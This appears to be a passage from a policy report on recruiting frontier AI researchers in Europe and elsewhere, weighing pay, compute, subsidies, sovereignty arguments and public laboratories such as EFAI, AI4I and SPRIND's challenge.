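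Tax reform would help start-ups recruit, but it can't close most of the pay gap. Someone who keeps 70 per cent of a €1 million gain still has much less than someone who keeps half of $16 million.

### Pay scales in established companies

Many large companies in Europe and Asia have advantages over start-ups, such as plenty of cash and publicly traded shares. But they often struggle to match the pay because a high salary for one researcher can push up pay for other staff. If a manufacturer with 1,000 engineers on €80,000 each hires a researcher for €1 million, and the engineers then win a 5 per cent rise, that rise costs the company another €4 million a year. Some firms have loosened their pay rules slightly. In 2019 the Japanese electronics company NEC began offering outstanding new research recruits more than 10 million yen a year, then about $90,000, well above its usual starting pay.

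Large American technology firms have pay scales too. Drawing on visa applications filed in 2024, Lang and colleagues put the salary for a top AI role at $214,000 at Meta and $203,000 at Amazon, compared with $353,000 at OpenAI and $320,000 at Anthropic. Meta went outside its scale by giving very large share packages to a few recruits in a separate group. A listed company in Seoul or Munich could do something similar, so pay scales are an obstacle more because of custom and fear of resentment than because of lack of money. Buying a stake in an AI developer avoids the problem, which may be one reason Samsung and ASML invested in Mistral.

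### Less compute to work with

Researchers also care about what a job will let them do. Lang and colleagues asked 40 senior recruiters in May 2025 why AI workers from other countries sought to move to the United States. Pay was the top factor for 53 per cent, and career growth, including access to frontier research, for another 30 per cent. The survey is small and gives the recruiters' view, not the researchers'.

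If an hour on one chip costs €2, a budget of €50 million a year buys 25 million chip-hours. A month-long run on 20,000 chips takes 14.4 million, so the firm could make one such run a year, with less than half its compute left for the experiments a team uses to decide what to train. Mistral has more to spend, and announced in March 2026 that it would borrow $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris. Cohere has promised to invest at least C$1.7 billion (a little over US$1 billion) in computing in Canada by 2030. By early November Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion.

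A small firm can still give each researcher as much compute as a large one. Forty researchers who share 2,000 chips have 50 each, the same as 2,000 researchers who share 100,000. They can test small ideas just as quickly, but they can't learn what happens at full scale, and experience at full scale makes a researcher valuable to the next employer. Someone who spends three years at the smaller firm may therefore give up future pay as well as present pay.

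### Foreign employers with local offices

A country can lose researchers to foreign labs without anyone emigrating. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and kept its main base there, and American labs now have offices in several European cities. An idea from a researcher in Zurich can help the employer use all its compute better, wherever the chips are. The employer can therefore pay according to its worldwide budget, and a Swiss firm faces much the same competition for researchers in Zurich as it would in San Francisco.

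In December 2024, OpenAI announced an office in Zurich with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind's office there: Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. Meta hired all three about six months later.

Many jobs at AI firms' local offices have little to do with frontier research. OpenAI employs more than 120 people in Ireland and plans to hire 450, according to *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026). The new roles include engineers who work with customers, privacy engineers and sales staff, and the Dublin lab helps customers build on existing models. Offices like this compete with Irish firms for software engineers but hire few frontier researchers, so a government would be mistaken to count these jobs as research.

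A real research office also benefits the host country. Its staff pay tax locally and can teach or advise nearby, and some eventually leave to start companies. Mensch worked at DeepMind in Paris before he co-founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta's laboratory in the same city. Mistral might not exist if American firms had not employed its founders in France. But the country gives up control, because managers abroad decide what the researchers work on and who may use the results.

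### Firms that recruit well anyway

China's developers are the biggest exception, and the pay model explains much of their success. Alibaba and ByteDance have large compute budgets. Chinese firms also face less foreign competition at home for customers and staff because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. However, they don't have Anthropic's share price, and Lu Zhang, a venture investor cited by 장, doubts that investors will value DeepSeek or Moonshot at the same multiples.

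DeepSeek has relied on other attractions. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing research gives engineers a sense of achievement and makes a company attractive to work for. This seems to work for the core team, since 31 people are credited on all seven of the company's main papers, and for many others, since it has grown to 356 credited authors. But DeepSeek could also offer large training runs, which Liang's hedge fund helped pay for. A firm that published everything but had few chips would be less attractive.

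Mistral is the best European example. Five of the 14 researchers credited on Meta's first Llama paper, published in 2023, went on to found or join the company. They received early shares and could keep working in Paris on models that outsiders can download. Its salaries look low at $127,000, compared with $320,000 at Anthropic, but these figures exclude shares and bonuses and cover different job titles. Mistral has clearly recruited more than a handful of good people, yet Stanford HAI counted only one notable French model for 2025 and seven from Anthropic. Limited compute may explain that gap better than any weakness in the team.

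Senior researchers who leave large firms can raise enough money to recruit almost anywhere. David Silver set up Ineffable Intelligence in London, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, chairs AMI Labs, which is based in Paris. Their reputations attract colleagues as well as investors, and the first recruits can receive stakes comparable to a founder's. Such large grants become harder to offer as the company grows. If a company worth €2 billion sets aside 15 per cent of its shares for staff, it has €300 million to give, which is €30 million each for ten people but only €1 million each for 300. The departures from Thinking Machines Lab show that even founders with large stakes may not stay.

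In Tokyo, Sakana AI (2026) offers researchers protected time for speculative work. Its chief technology officer, Llion Jones, helped to invent the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and has argued that the design's success has narrowed what researchers feel free to try. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, joined as chief scientific adviser in September 2026. The offer suits people who are tired of making existing models bigger, and the chief executive, David Ha, has said that a Japanese company with limited resources should look for other routes. People drawn by the offer are not necessarily experts in large training runs. Sakana AI is only now starting to pre-train its own language models and expects to release the first, a small one, in spring 2027, according to its October announcement (Sakana AI, 2026).

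Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers each biologist received and found that employers that let scientists publish and pursue their own research offered roughly a quarter less. If AI researchers would accept a similar cut for that freedom, it could make up for the difference between €1 million and €750,000, but not for one between €10 million and €1 million. A few people might accept far less than the average suggests, and a small lab needs to find only those few.

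The appeal of national purpose is harder to assess because it usually comes with other benefits. Someone who joins Mistral to strengthen European technology also gets shares, colleagues from the same laboratories and a job in Paris. Firms that can offer only patriotism and an ordinary salary will probably attract people who had already decided to stay in the country, and may lose them when an American lab opens an office nearby.

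## The case for public money, and the case against it

A firm that loses a frontier researcher to an American lab may have made the right decision for itself, because keeping the person would have cost more than the firm could gain, but the country may still be worse off. Arguments for public money mostly start from this gap between a researcher's value to one employer and their value to the whole country. The main argument against it is that the money may go to higher pay for people who would have done the research anyway.

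### Benefits that spread beyond the employer

Economists call a benefit that reaches others without the employer being paid for it a spillover. Ideas spread to rival firms through papers, conversations and job changes, and former employees start companies, as Mistral's founders did. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, cites a survey by the economist Zvi Griliches in which most estimates of society's return on research and development fall between 20 and 60 per cent. Romer also cites a calculation by Chad Jones and John Williams that the best level of research spending could be four times the actual level.

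The pay model used earlier shows how large the gap could be for AI. Suppose a country has ten firms that each spend €50 million a year on compute, and a researcher at one of them has an idea that saves 2 per cent. After the discounts for ideas that fail and for colleagues' help, the idea is worth €100,000 a year to each firm that uses it. If it spreads to all ten, the country gains €1 million a year, of which the employer gets a tenth. A subsidy that covered the difference would raise the researcher's pay to roughly what ordinary researchers earn at frontier labs, which is still far below Meta's largest offers.

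The example assumes that the benefits stay in the country. If ideas crossed borders easily, the ten firms could pick this one up from California without the subsidy. Moretti's finding that inventors do better near others in their field suggests that some of the benefit is local. Frontier labs' secrecy makes the calculation harder, because it slows the spread of ideas to neighbours as well as to foreigners. Griliches surveyed research of every kind, and firms guard most of it less closely than frontier labs guard their training methods.

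In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argues for a public AI institute partly on the grounds that it would attract start-ups and venture capital, which would then keep growing without public support. That is possible, but it depends on investors and customers, who have so far been scarcer in Europe than in the United States.

### Training that rivals can poach

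In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished two kinds of training. Firm-specific training, such as learning a company's own software, makes a worker more productive only at that company. General training is useful to many employers. A firm that pays for general training may not get its money back, because a rival that paid nothing can offer the trained worker the full market wage.

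Most of what people learn from large training runs is useful at any frontier lab. Suppose a lab lets a graduate help with such runs, and the graduate's mistakes and senior colleagues' time cost it €400,000 over two years. The graduate's work was worth €100,000 a year to any lab before this training and is worth €500,000 a year after it. The extra value covers the cost in a year, but the lab gets none of that value if it has to pay €500,000 a year to keep the graduate.

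Becker expected workers to pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned, as apprentices often do, so he did not conclude that firms would train too few people. The case for public money therefore also has to assume that beginners can't afford to pay. In the example, the graduate couldn't cover the cost even by working for nothing for two years, which would save the lab €200,000, half the cost.

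The evidence that labs train too few people is thin. Labs do large training runs anyway, so having a beginner help with one adds little to the compute bill. DeepSeek trained much of its own team, and PhD interns in China are paid well rather than asked to accept low wages. The argument is more convincing for countries where no company does large training runs, because graduates there have nowhere to learn.

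A government that pays to train researchers can lose them afterwards, just as a firm can. The54's letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) calls for flagship institutions for European talent, which would at least give trained researchers somewhere in Europe to work.

### Exposure to foreign suppliers

Politicians most often argue for public money by warning against dependence on foreign AI. This argument rests on the assumptions that the best models matter greatly to security and the economy, that weaker models are a poor substitute, and that a foreign government or company might cut off access or raise the price. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht follows the argument to its conclusion, which is that if the owners of frontier systems become as powerful as states, any reasonable country would want its own system, whatever the cost.

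According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an American export order on 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably enforce a rule based on nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* attributes the order to a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back only for a small group of approved organisations.

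The EU agreed with Anthropic in early June that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get Mythos 5, but access came only three months later, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The United States also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a time. In July the European Commission wrote in an action plan that without its own compute, models and data, Europe would remain a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off", as The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports. The European AI Forum, which lobbies for European developers, called the US order a "reckoning for years of hesitation".

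These events show that a supplier's government can cut off access without warning. They are weaker evidence of how much damage a cutoff would do, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working throughout. American customers also lost Fable 5, which gave Washington a reason to end the ban quickly. A future order that spared them could last longer.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* warns of "unfavourable terms of trade", meaning that foreign suppliers could charge more once customers had no alternative. There is no comparable example of this happening. Competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limits the risk for now, but would limit it much less if one lab pulled far ahead.

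Hiring researchers would also remove only part of Europe's dependence on American technology. A European lab would still need chips designed by American companies, and many labs rent theirs from American cloud providers. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) describes the bill as a way for the Commerce Department to control who may use American technology from abroad. If it became law, a future order could restrict a European lab's use of rented chips as well as its access to American models.

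### Money chasing a fixed number of people

Romer's objection to research subsidies begins with the fact that total spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay. A subsidy raises spending, but the nation gets more research only if the number of researchers rises. If that number is fixed, the whole increase goes into pay, and firms and public bodies pay more for the same people. Each subsidised firm may well hire more researchers, but only by taking them from other employers.

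The economist Austan Goolsbee looked for this effect in American data. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) compares government research spending with scientists' wages in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. Most R&D spending goes on pay, and the number of scientists responds little to wages, so extra funding can raise wages without adding much research. Goolsbee found that government spending raised wages significantly, above all for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A programme credited with 150 additional years of research work may therefore have added only 100 to 115.

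Postrel points out in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get these pay rises. This makes it more likely that government money caused the rises, since a general boom in engineering would have lifted everyone's pay. Postrel also quotes Goolsbee's warning that government demand for electrical engineers forces computer manufacturers that receive no public money to offer higher pay, so they can afford less research of their own.

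The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. Suppose it is 0.2. Spending is pay multiplied by the number of researchers, so its percentage increase is roughly the sum of theirs. A 10 per cent increase in spending would therefore raise pay by about 8.3 per cent and the number of researchers by about 1.7 per cent.

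Employing 100 researchers at €1 million each costs €100 million. Another €10 million brings in fewer than two more, at about €6 million each, because most of it goes on raises for the first hundred. The table shows how quickly the cost per additional researcher falls as supply becomes more responsive to pay.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay from 10% more spending | Rise in researchers | Cost of one more researcher |
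|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | None | No amount is enough |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 1.7% | 6 times average pay |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2 times average pay |
| 3 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 1.3 times average pay |

Nobody has measured the elasticity of supply for frontier researchers, but it is probably very low over a few months. The objection applies to money spent on pay, though, and a frontier lab spends most of its money on compute. Chips are scarce too, so large government purchases may also raise their price, but chip makers can expand production faster than a lab can train experienced researchers.

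A subsidy may also be unfair, because if most of it becomes higher pay, taxpayers on average incomes are giving money to some of the best-paid employees in the world.

### What happens when supply responds, and when people move

The supply of researchers does respond to pay, given time. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen, in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), found that American students' choice of engineering responded strongly to the earnings they could expect. Romer thought that poor information slowed the response. His assistant asked the top ten American graduate departments in each of six science and engineering fields what their graduates earned, and none of the 60 departments provided the information. Romer proposed funding supply directly, through new fellowships for graduate students and grants to universities that trained more scientists. Poor information is hardly the obstacle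 in AI, because newspapers around the world have reported the pay packages.

A lack of experience limits the supply of frontier AI researchers, and DeepSeek's team grew quickly because the company kept training large models. If that is typical, public money spent on compute and training would add more researchers than the same money spent on pay.

The weak point of this reply is how long training takes. A student who starts a first degree in 2027 and goes on to a doctorate will finish in about 2035. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) takes its deadline from an EU envoy, and experts advising the Commission think the next one or two years could be decisive. Anyone who accepts such a short deadline can't rely on universities to meet it. Training people already in the field is quicker, but even that may come too late if AI systems take over much of the research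 by 2028, as OpenAI hopes.

The other reply is that a national government cares where researchers live as well as how many there are in the world. A country that hires 20 people from abroad gains their work, their taxes and any local spillovers even if the world total doesn't change. The supply available to one small country also responds far more to pay than world supply does, because hiring 20 people out of well over a thousand would barely raise pay worldwide.

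Taxes can recover a good part of the cost. Suppose a government pays half of a €1 million salary to bring someone in and collects 45 per cent of the salary in tax. It spends €500,000, gets back €450,000 and needs spillovers worth only €50,000 a year to break even. But this holds only if the person would otherwise have stayed away. If half the recruits would have come anyway, the government pays for two people to gain one, and each one gained has to bring spillovers of €550,000. The result depends heavily on the share of recruits who would have come anyway, which is very hard to observe.

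Goolsbee's warning applies here too. If the country hires its 20 people from its own start-ups, it gains no one and raises the start-ups' costs.

### Allies bidding against each other

Relocation helps the country that wins a researcher but does nothing for the bidding countries as a group. Suppose France and Germany would each gain €600,000 a year in spillovers from the same person, who would move to either country for the salary an employer there already offers. If neither offers a subsidy, one of them gets the full €600,000. If they compete, each has a reason to raise its offer until it reaches €600,000, and the winner then spends its entire gain on the subsidy.

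One reply is that some of the bidding is against the United States and brings people to Europe who would not otherwise have come. Another is to pool the money. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of countries outside the two leading powers could build frontier models, and that these countries need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty. The Centre for Future Generations would admit Britain, Switzerland and Canada to its proposed institute alongside EU members.

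Pooling would also give the researchers more compute, which raises their value in the pay model. It is politically difficult because each member wants some of the spending at home. *CERN for AI*, the Centre's original 2024 plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, cites a European programme in which 16 countries shared a budget of less than €100 million to build models in their own languages. The plan calls for a single site for staff and at most five for chips, so most of the countries paying would have neither.

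### Whether compute should come first

Many people would have governments buy chips and power before spending on researchers, though few argue for ignoring researchers altogether. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, which the Commission published in July 2026. The experts put computing infrastructure and the energy to run it first for the next two years, and named attracting and keeping talent as a further barrier.

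Europe's shortage of compute is severe. Stanciuc (2026) puts its share of the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 5 per cent in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. A group of European economists and officials wants 15 per cent by 2030. Tripling Europe's share would require more than tripling its capacity, because the world total is also growing. If that total grew fivefold by 2030, Europe would need 15 times the capacity it has today.

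In the pay model, a researcher's value rises in proportion to the compute budget, which supports buying compute first. But the model also makes compute worth less to a team that wastes it. The Centre for Future Generations notes that few European companies apart from Mistral have the experience to make full use of the very large clusters the EU plans to build.

If a project fails, a government can rent out its chips, while its researchers can leave. Juijn and colleagues use this difference to argue that their plan is less risky than it looks. Chips lose value quickly when better ones appear, which weakens the argument, but a government would probably still recover more from a cluster than from salaries it had already paid.

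### Buying access or building at home

A country that mainly fears being cut off from frontier AI might do better to secure access to foreign models than to build a rival to OpenAI. The fullest case for this is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published in September 2026. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the group behind it, which included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, edited the text. The group considers guaranteed access to frontier AI essential. It discusses both building European models and securing access to foreign ones, but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would cost so much.

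Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, reports the group's figure of about €800 billion over the first three years. The group thinks a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst course, since Europe would spend a great deal and still depend on others. It also notes that customers pay a hundred times as much for access to American frontier models as for those of a European developer that follows close behind.

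The group instead proposes a trade it calls "compute for access". American and Chinese firms urgently need places to build data centres. France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal have cheap electricity, and old industrial sites in Germany and Poland already have large grid connections. A host country would offer land, power and fast permits. In return, the firm would guarantee by contract that the host's customers got the same models as its customers at home, including those released only to selected partners. A firm that broke the contract could lose its favourable electricity supply or, in the extreme case, its chips. Willing EU states would also use Europe's control of parts of the supply chain, above all ASML's chip-making machines, as leverage.

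RAND Europe (2025) advised the EU to seek "strategic indispensability" so that it could negotiate continued access. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* defines sovereignty as leverage and choice, which do not require ownership.

The main weakness of the deal is that a contract binds the company but not its government. In June 2026 Anthropic was willing to serve its foreign customers but cut them off because the law required it. A host country could threaten the data centres of a firm that had done nothing wrong, but the firm would still have to persuade the American government to lift the ban. Threatening to withhold ASML's machines puts more direct pressure on the American government, though it invites retaliation and needs the Dutch government to agree. The deal would discourage a cut-off without ruling one out.

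The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to spend €30 billion to €35 billion over three years on AI infrastructure, staff and operations. Juijn and colleagues' breakdown adds up to €31.5 billion: €13 billion for chips, €5 billion for the connections between them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for staff, and the rest for energy and other operations. The staff budget would pay 3,000 people an average of €500,000 a year.

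The plan's figure for staff costs now looks low. At Anthropic's recent spending per worker, 3,000 people would cost about €10 billion over three years, more than twice that figure. Public employees may accept lower pay, and many of the 3,000 would not be frontier researchers, but the plan depends on attracting some who are.

The estimates for Europe differ enormously, partly because they cover different things:

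| Source | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues, 2024 | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | An institute with 200,000 Nvidia superchips and 3,000 staff |
| Ursula von der Leyen, November 2026 | €500 billion | Compute and European frontier models, from public and private money |
| Schnitzer's group, 2026 | About €800 billion over the first three years | A serious attempt to catch up with the frontier |
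| Schnitzer, September 2026 | About €1.3 trillion by 2030 | Data centres needing 45 gigawatts of power |

Commission president von der Leyen gave the €500 billion figure after a summit in Dublin, according to *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (trend.at, 2026). *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (trend.at, 2026) reports Schnitzer's data-centre figure and the warning that European companies can't raise the money by themselves. The €800 billion estimate is believable given that the four largest cloud companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

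Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips to be competitive with leading companies in 2026, and the frontier has since moved far beyond their budget. However, they wanted to pursue several neglected lines of research at once to make AI trustworthy, rather than beat American labs at their own methods. They hoped that one of these lines would change the field. DeepSeek's success strengthened the Centre's belief that the richest developer does not always win.

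Both sides agree that spending too little is wasteful. Juijn and colleagues argue that a small project would produce inferior models that hardly anyone would use, and Schnitzer's group would probably say the same of the project Juijn and colleagues propose. Its €31.5 billion budget might produce important research, but it is about a twenty-fifth of what Schnitzer's group thinks a serious attempt to catch up would cost.

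The institute might still be worth its price as insurance. It would cost about €10.5 billion a year. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year of a cut-off that would cost the EU €210 billion, and the institute's models would prevent half of that loss, the expected saving would also be €10.5 billion a year. A €210 billion loss is a little over 1 per cent of the EU's yearly output. The June ban lasted 19 days and left other models available, so it surely cost far less. A long embargo on all American models could cost much more, especially once companies had built their work around them.

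### Three aims that need different people

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build or run important AI systems without depending on foreign firms, and politicians often use the phrase for several goals at once. Matching the frontier is the most expensive goal. It requires most of the scarce skills described so far, including experience of making decisions in a full-size pre-training run. A country needs these skills every year, because a model that matches the frontier in 2027 will be behind it in 2028. Most of the spending in the €500 billion and €800 billion estimates relates to this goal.

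Adapting and running existing models costs far less than training a frontier model. A government or company can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, train it further for a particular job and run it on its own machines. Nobody abroad can then switch off that copy. OpenRSI's post-training exercise on a 122-billion-parameter model would cost about €42,000 at €2 per chip-hour. The work needs good engineers and post-training specialists, who are much easier to find than people with frontier pre-training experience.

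Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, argues that many public and private tasks don't need the most advanced models, and that a smaller one can match them on specialised work. But the experts advising the Commission consider weaker models an imperfect substitute on the hardest tasks, such as finding flaws in software before an attacker does. Downloaded models also become outdated, and their makers may stop publishing new ones. Nič reports that China, where many of the best downloadable models are made, is considering limits on access to its models.

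To understand AI models well enough to govern them, a government needs people who can test the models and judge their makers' claims. Those people can do this without building a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, although the British government has no frontier model. Grimm argues in *Getting frontier access* that such institutes are also the best way for European governments to get reliable access to frontier models, presumably because labs have a reason to work with a capable tester. The EU plans to support its own capacity to evaluate models in 2027, and The Record notes that most outside evaluators are based elsewhere.

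The case for public money therefore depends on the government's aim. A government that wants to regulate AI well can gain a great deal from a few dozen capable people, and one that wants hospitals and ministries to keep working during a cut-off can start with open models and ordinary engineers. Taxpayers would bear the very high pay of frontier researchers mainly if a government tried to match the frontier, and that pay would be a small part of the total cost compared with chips and power.

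## Public money for laboratories that build models

Governments pay for model building in five main ways, and the method largely determines what researchers can be offered. A government that sets up a laboratory usually has to pay the whole salary from the laboratory's budget. If it instead gives a company a grant, buys shares in it or pays for its chips, the company does the hiring and can offer its own shares on top of a salary.

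| Form of funding | Who employs the researchers | What decides their pay | Who has the rights to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New public or non-profit laboratory | The laboratory | Its budget and, in many countries, public-sector pay rules | The laboratory, which often publishes them |
| Staged grant | A company, often a start-up | The company, using the grant and its own shares | The company, unless the grant requires publication |
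| State shareholding | A company | The company, using salary and shares | The company, though the state gains if its stake rises in value |
| Subsidised compute | Whichever company or university wins the machine time | The employer, which has more money left for salaries | The employer, sometimes with a duty to publish |
| Help with recruitment costs | A company or university | The employer, with the state paying part | The employer |

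### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. EFAI is a public laboratory that is still mostly a plan. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes it as an open, non-profit research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

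EFAI begins with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, apparently as part of that sum. They include the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million chip-hours a year on public machines for five years. At €2 an hour, that would be worth €1 billion in total, so the machine time may be worth about as much as the cash.

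A hundred million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, fewer than the 13,800 that Mistral is buying for one data centre near Paris. The hours would be enough for almost seven month-long runs on 20,000 chips, if EFAI could get that many chips at once. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000, but its other users would have to stop work for most of each run. If the countries instead hand out the hours in small amounts on several machines, EFAI's staff will get little practice at large runs.

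The budget also limits hiring. If EFAI spent half of its €160 million a year in private money on staff, it could employ 160 people at an average of €500,000, or about 90 at the roughly $1 million that ordinary researchers at frontier labs earn. Ninety good researchers would make a serious laboratory, since DeepSeek credited 148 technical staff on its V3 model, but few of them could be stars. The pay model values a researcher at a thousandth of the compute budget, which is €200,000 a year at EFAI. It halves the value of an idea because rivals soon learn it, but that matters less to a non-profit that wants its ideas to spread. Without that discount, the researcher is worth €400,000.

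The countries intend to run EFAI through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for projects shared by at least three member states. The Commission has to approve each consortium. It had not yet approved this one at the launch, but promised to speed up the process.

EFAI is almost certainly the Frontier AI initiative that France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. Both have the same three founders and plan for a non-profit laboratory with public and private money, and the initials match "European Frontier AI". Five more countries have since joined. The change of name fits a change of emphasis. According to the launch statement, the initiative will look beyond large language models and take on projects too long-term for venture capital. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists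 physical AI and world models, which predict how an environment will change, among the early priorities.

The project is behind its original schedule. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported in January that the launch was due in late March. It came eight months later, and the laboratory will open about a year after the original launch date. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year. If so, after a year's delay the same money would cover less than a third as much of that cost. The delay would hurt a laboratory trying to match the leading models much more than one looking for a different method.

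The known recruitment plans are promising but vague. The 2025 announcement mentioned competitive salaries, scientific freedom, efficient computing and unique data. According to Bertuzzi, 30 leading researchers had backed the project by January 2026, but backing a proposal is a much smaller step than leaving a job for it. The advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

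EFAI has promised open science, which should attract researchers who miss publishing. But American labs can use the published results too, and they have far more chips to build on them. Europe would still gain if the researchers behind the ideas stayed and founded companies, which is the hope expressed in the launch statement. The Centre for Future Generations had imagined a more guarded laboratory for security-sensitive research that would need protection from espionage. An open laboratory could do some of that research, but it would have to decide early which results to withhold.

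EFAI has no laboratory staff or models by which to judge it. Its cash and machine time are together worth about €400 million a year, around 4 per cent of the yearly cost of the institute that Juijn and colleagues proposed. AMI Labs, a start-up in Paris, could spend about the same amount each year if it used up its first funding round in two and a half years.

### What other public laboratories offer

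AI4I, a state-backed institute in Turin that develops AI for industry, was looking for heads of research laboratories in August 2026. AI4I's *CALL* (2026) offers €70,000 to €120,000 a year, plus a bonus of 25 to 35 per cent for meeting targets. A laboratory head could therefore earn at most €162,000 a year, less than a fifth of an ordinary frontier researcher's pay. Recruits who move to Italy may also qualify for a large tax exemption.

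Research funding makes the job more attractive than the salary alone would. An earlier notice, AI4I's *CALL* (2025), offered renewable four-year appointments that could become permanent, and a start-up grant similar to the European Research Council's Starting Grant, which is normally up to €1.5 million over five years. The institute also supports patents, licences and new companies. These terms might suit a professor who wants a team and some independence, but someone with stock still vesting at Anthropic would need a strong personal reason to move to Turin.

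RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, is another EU scheme that avoids creating a single employer. It works as a distributed network and has €107 million from the EU's research programme, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. In November 2026 the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, a group with centres from 17 countries, won the competition to run the pilot, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). Shared equally, the budget would give each country about €6 million. That can pay for doctoral students and joint projects but is too little to train a large model, and most researchers would presumably stay on their own institutes' pay scales.

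Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released the Falcon language models, and in 2023 Falcon-40B led Hugging Face's ranking of open models. In February 2024 the institute's parent body promised $300 million to a foundation that would support Falcon's development. By then, American and Chinese open models had started to overtake Falcon. Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, who had worked on Falcon, went on to found Adaptive ML, a company that helps businesses adapt language models.

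In May 2025 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Abu Dhabi AI university that released *K2-Horizon*, opened a laboratory in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley, to recruit researchers where they already live. It also has teams in Paris and Abu Dhabi. Recruits in Sunnyvale do not have to move their families or give up the safety of having other employers nearby. However, the institute loses some of the usual benefits of state funding, because the staff pay their taxes in California and any start-ups they found will probably stay there. It also has to retain staff who can easily leave for Google or OpenAI.

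*K2-Horizon* shows that a public institute can hire people able to train a very large model, even if the result is behind the frontier. Few publicly funded teams have trained one as large. Other countries can use the documentation to train their own staff.

### SPRIND's ten teams

Germany is funding small companies through a competition from which most will drop out. SPRIND (2026), the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, announced on 17 July that ten teams would share its €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge. Three teams are from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. They beat applicants from more than 30 countries.

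The agency divides the money into three stages. Every team receives up to €3 million for the period to February 2027. A jury then picks up to six teams, which get another €8 million each, and later up to three finalists, which get a further €15.5 million each. A team that reaches the end receives up to €26.5 million in total. The stages cost €30 million, €48 million and €46.5 million, which together is almost the whole budget.

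If every team had an equal chance, each could expect about €12.5 million on average. Only the three winners would receive the full €26.5 million, and a researcher who joined a team in July 2026 could count on about seven months of public funding. Funding teams in stages protects taxpayers from paying for two years of a project that has clearly failed, but it makes recruiting people with secure jobs harder. Teams may raise private money at any time, and the better ones will probably need to.

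SPRIND takes no shares in return. A start-up that sold €26.5 million of new shares and was worth €130 million afterwards would give up about a fifth of its equity. Under the challenge, the founders keep that fifth and can use it to attract staff. The companies employ the researchers, set their pay and keep the results. Seven of the ten teams are outside Germany, so much of the benefit will reach German taxpayers only if it spreads across borders.

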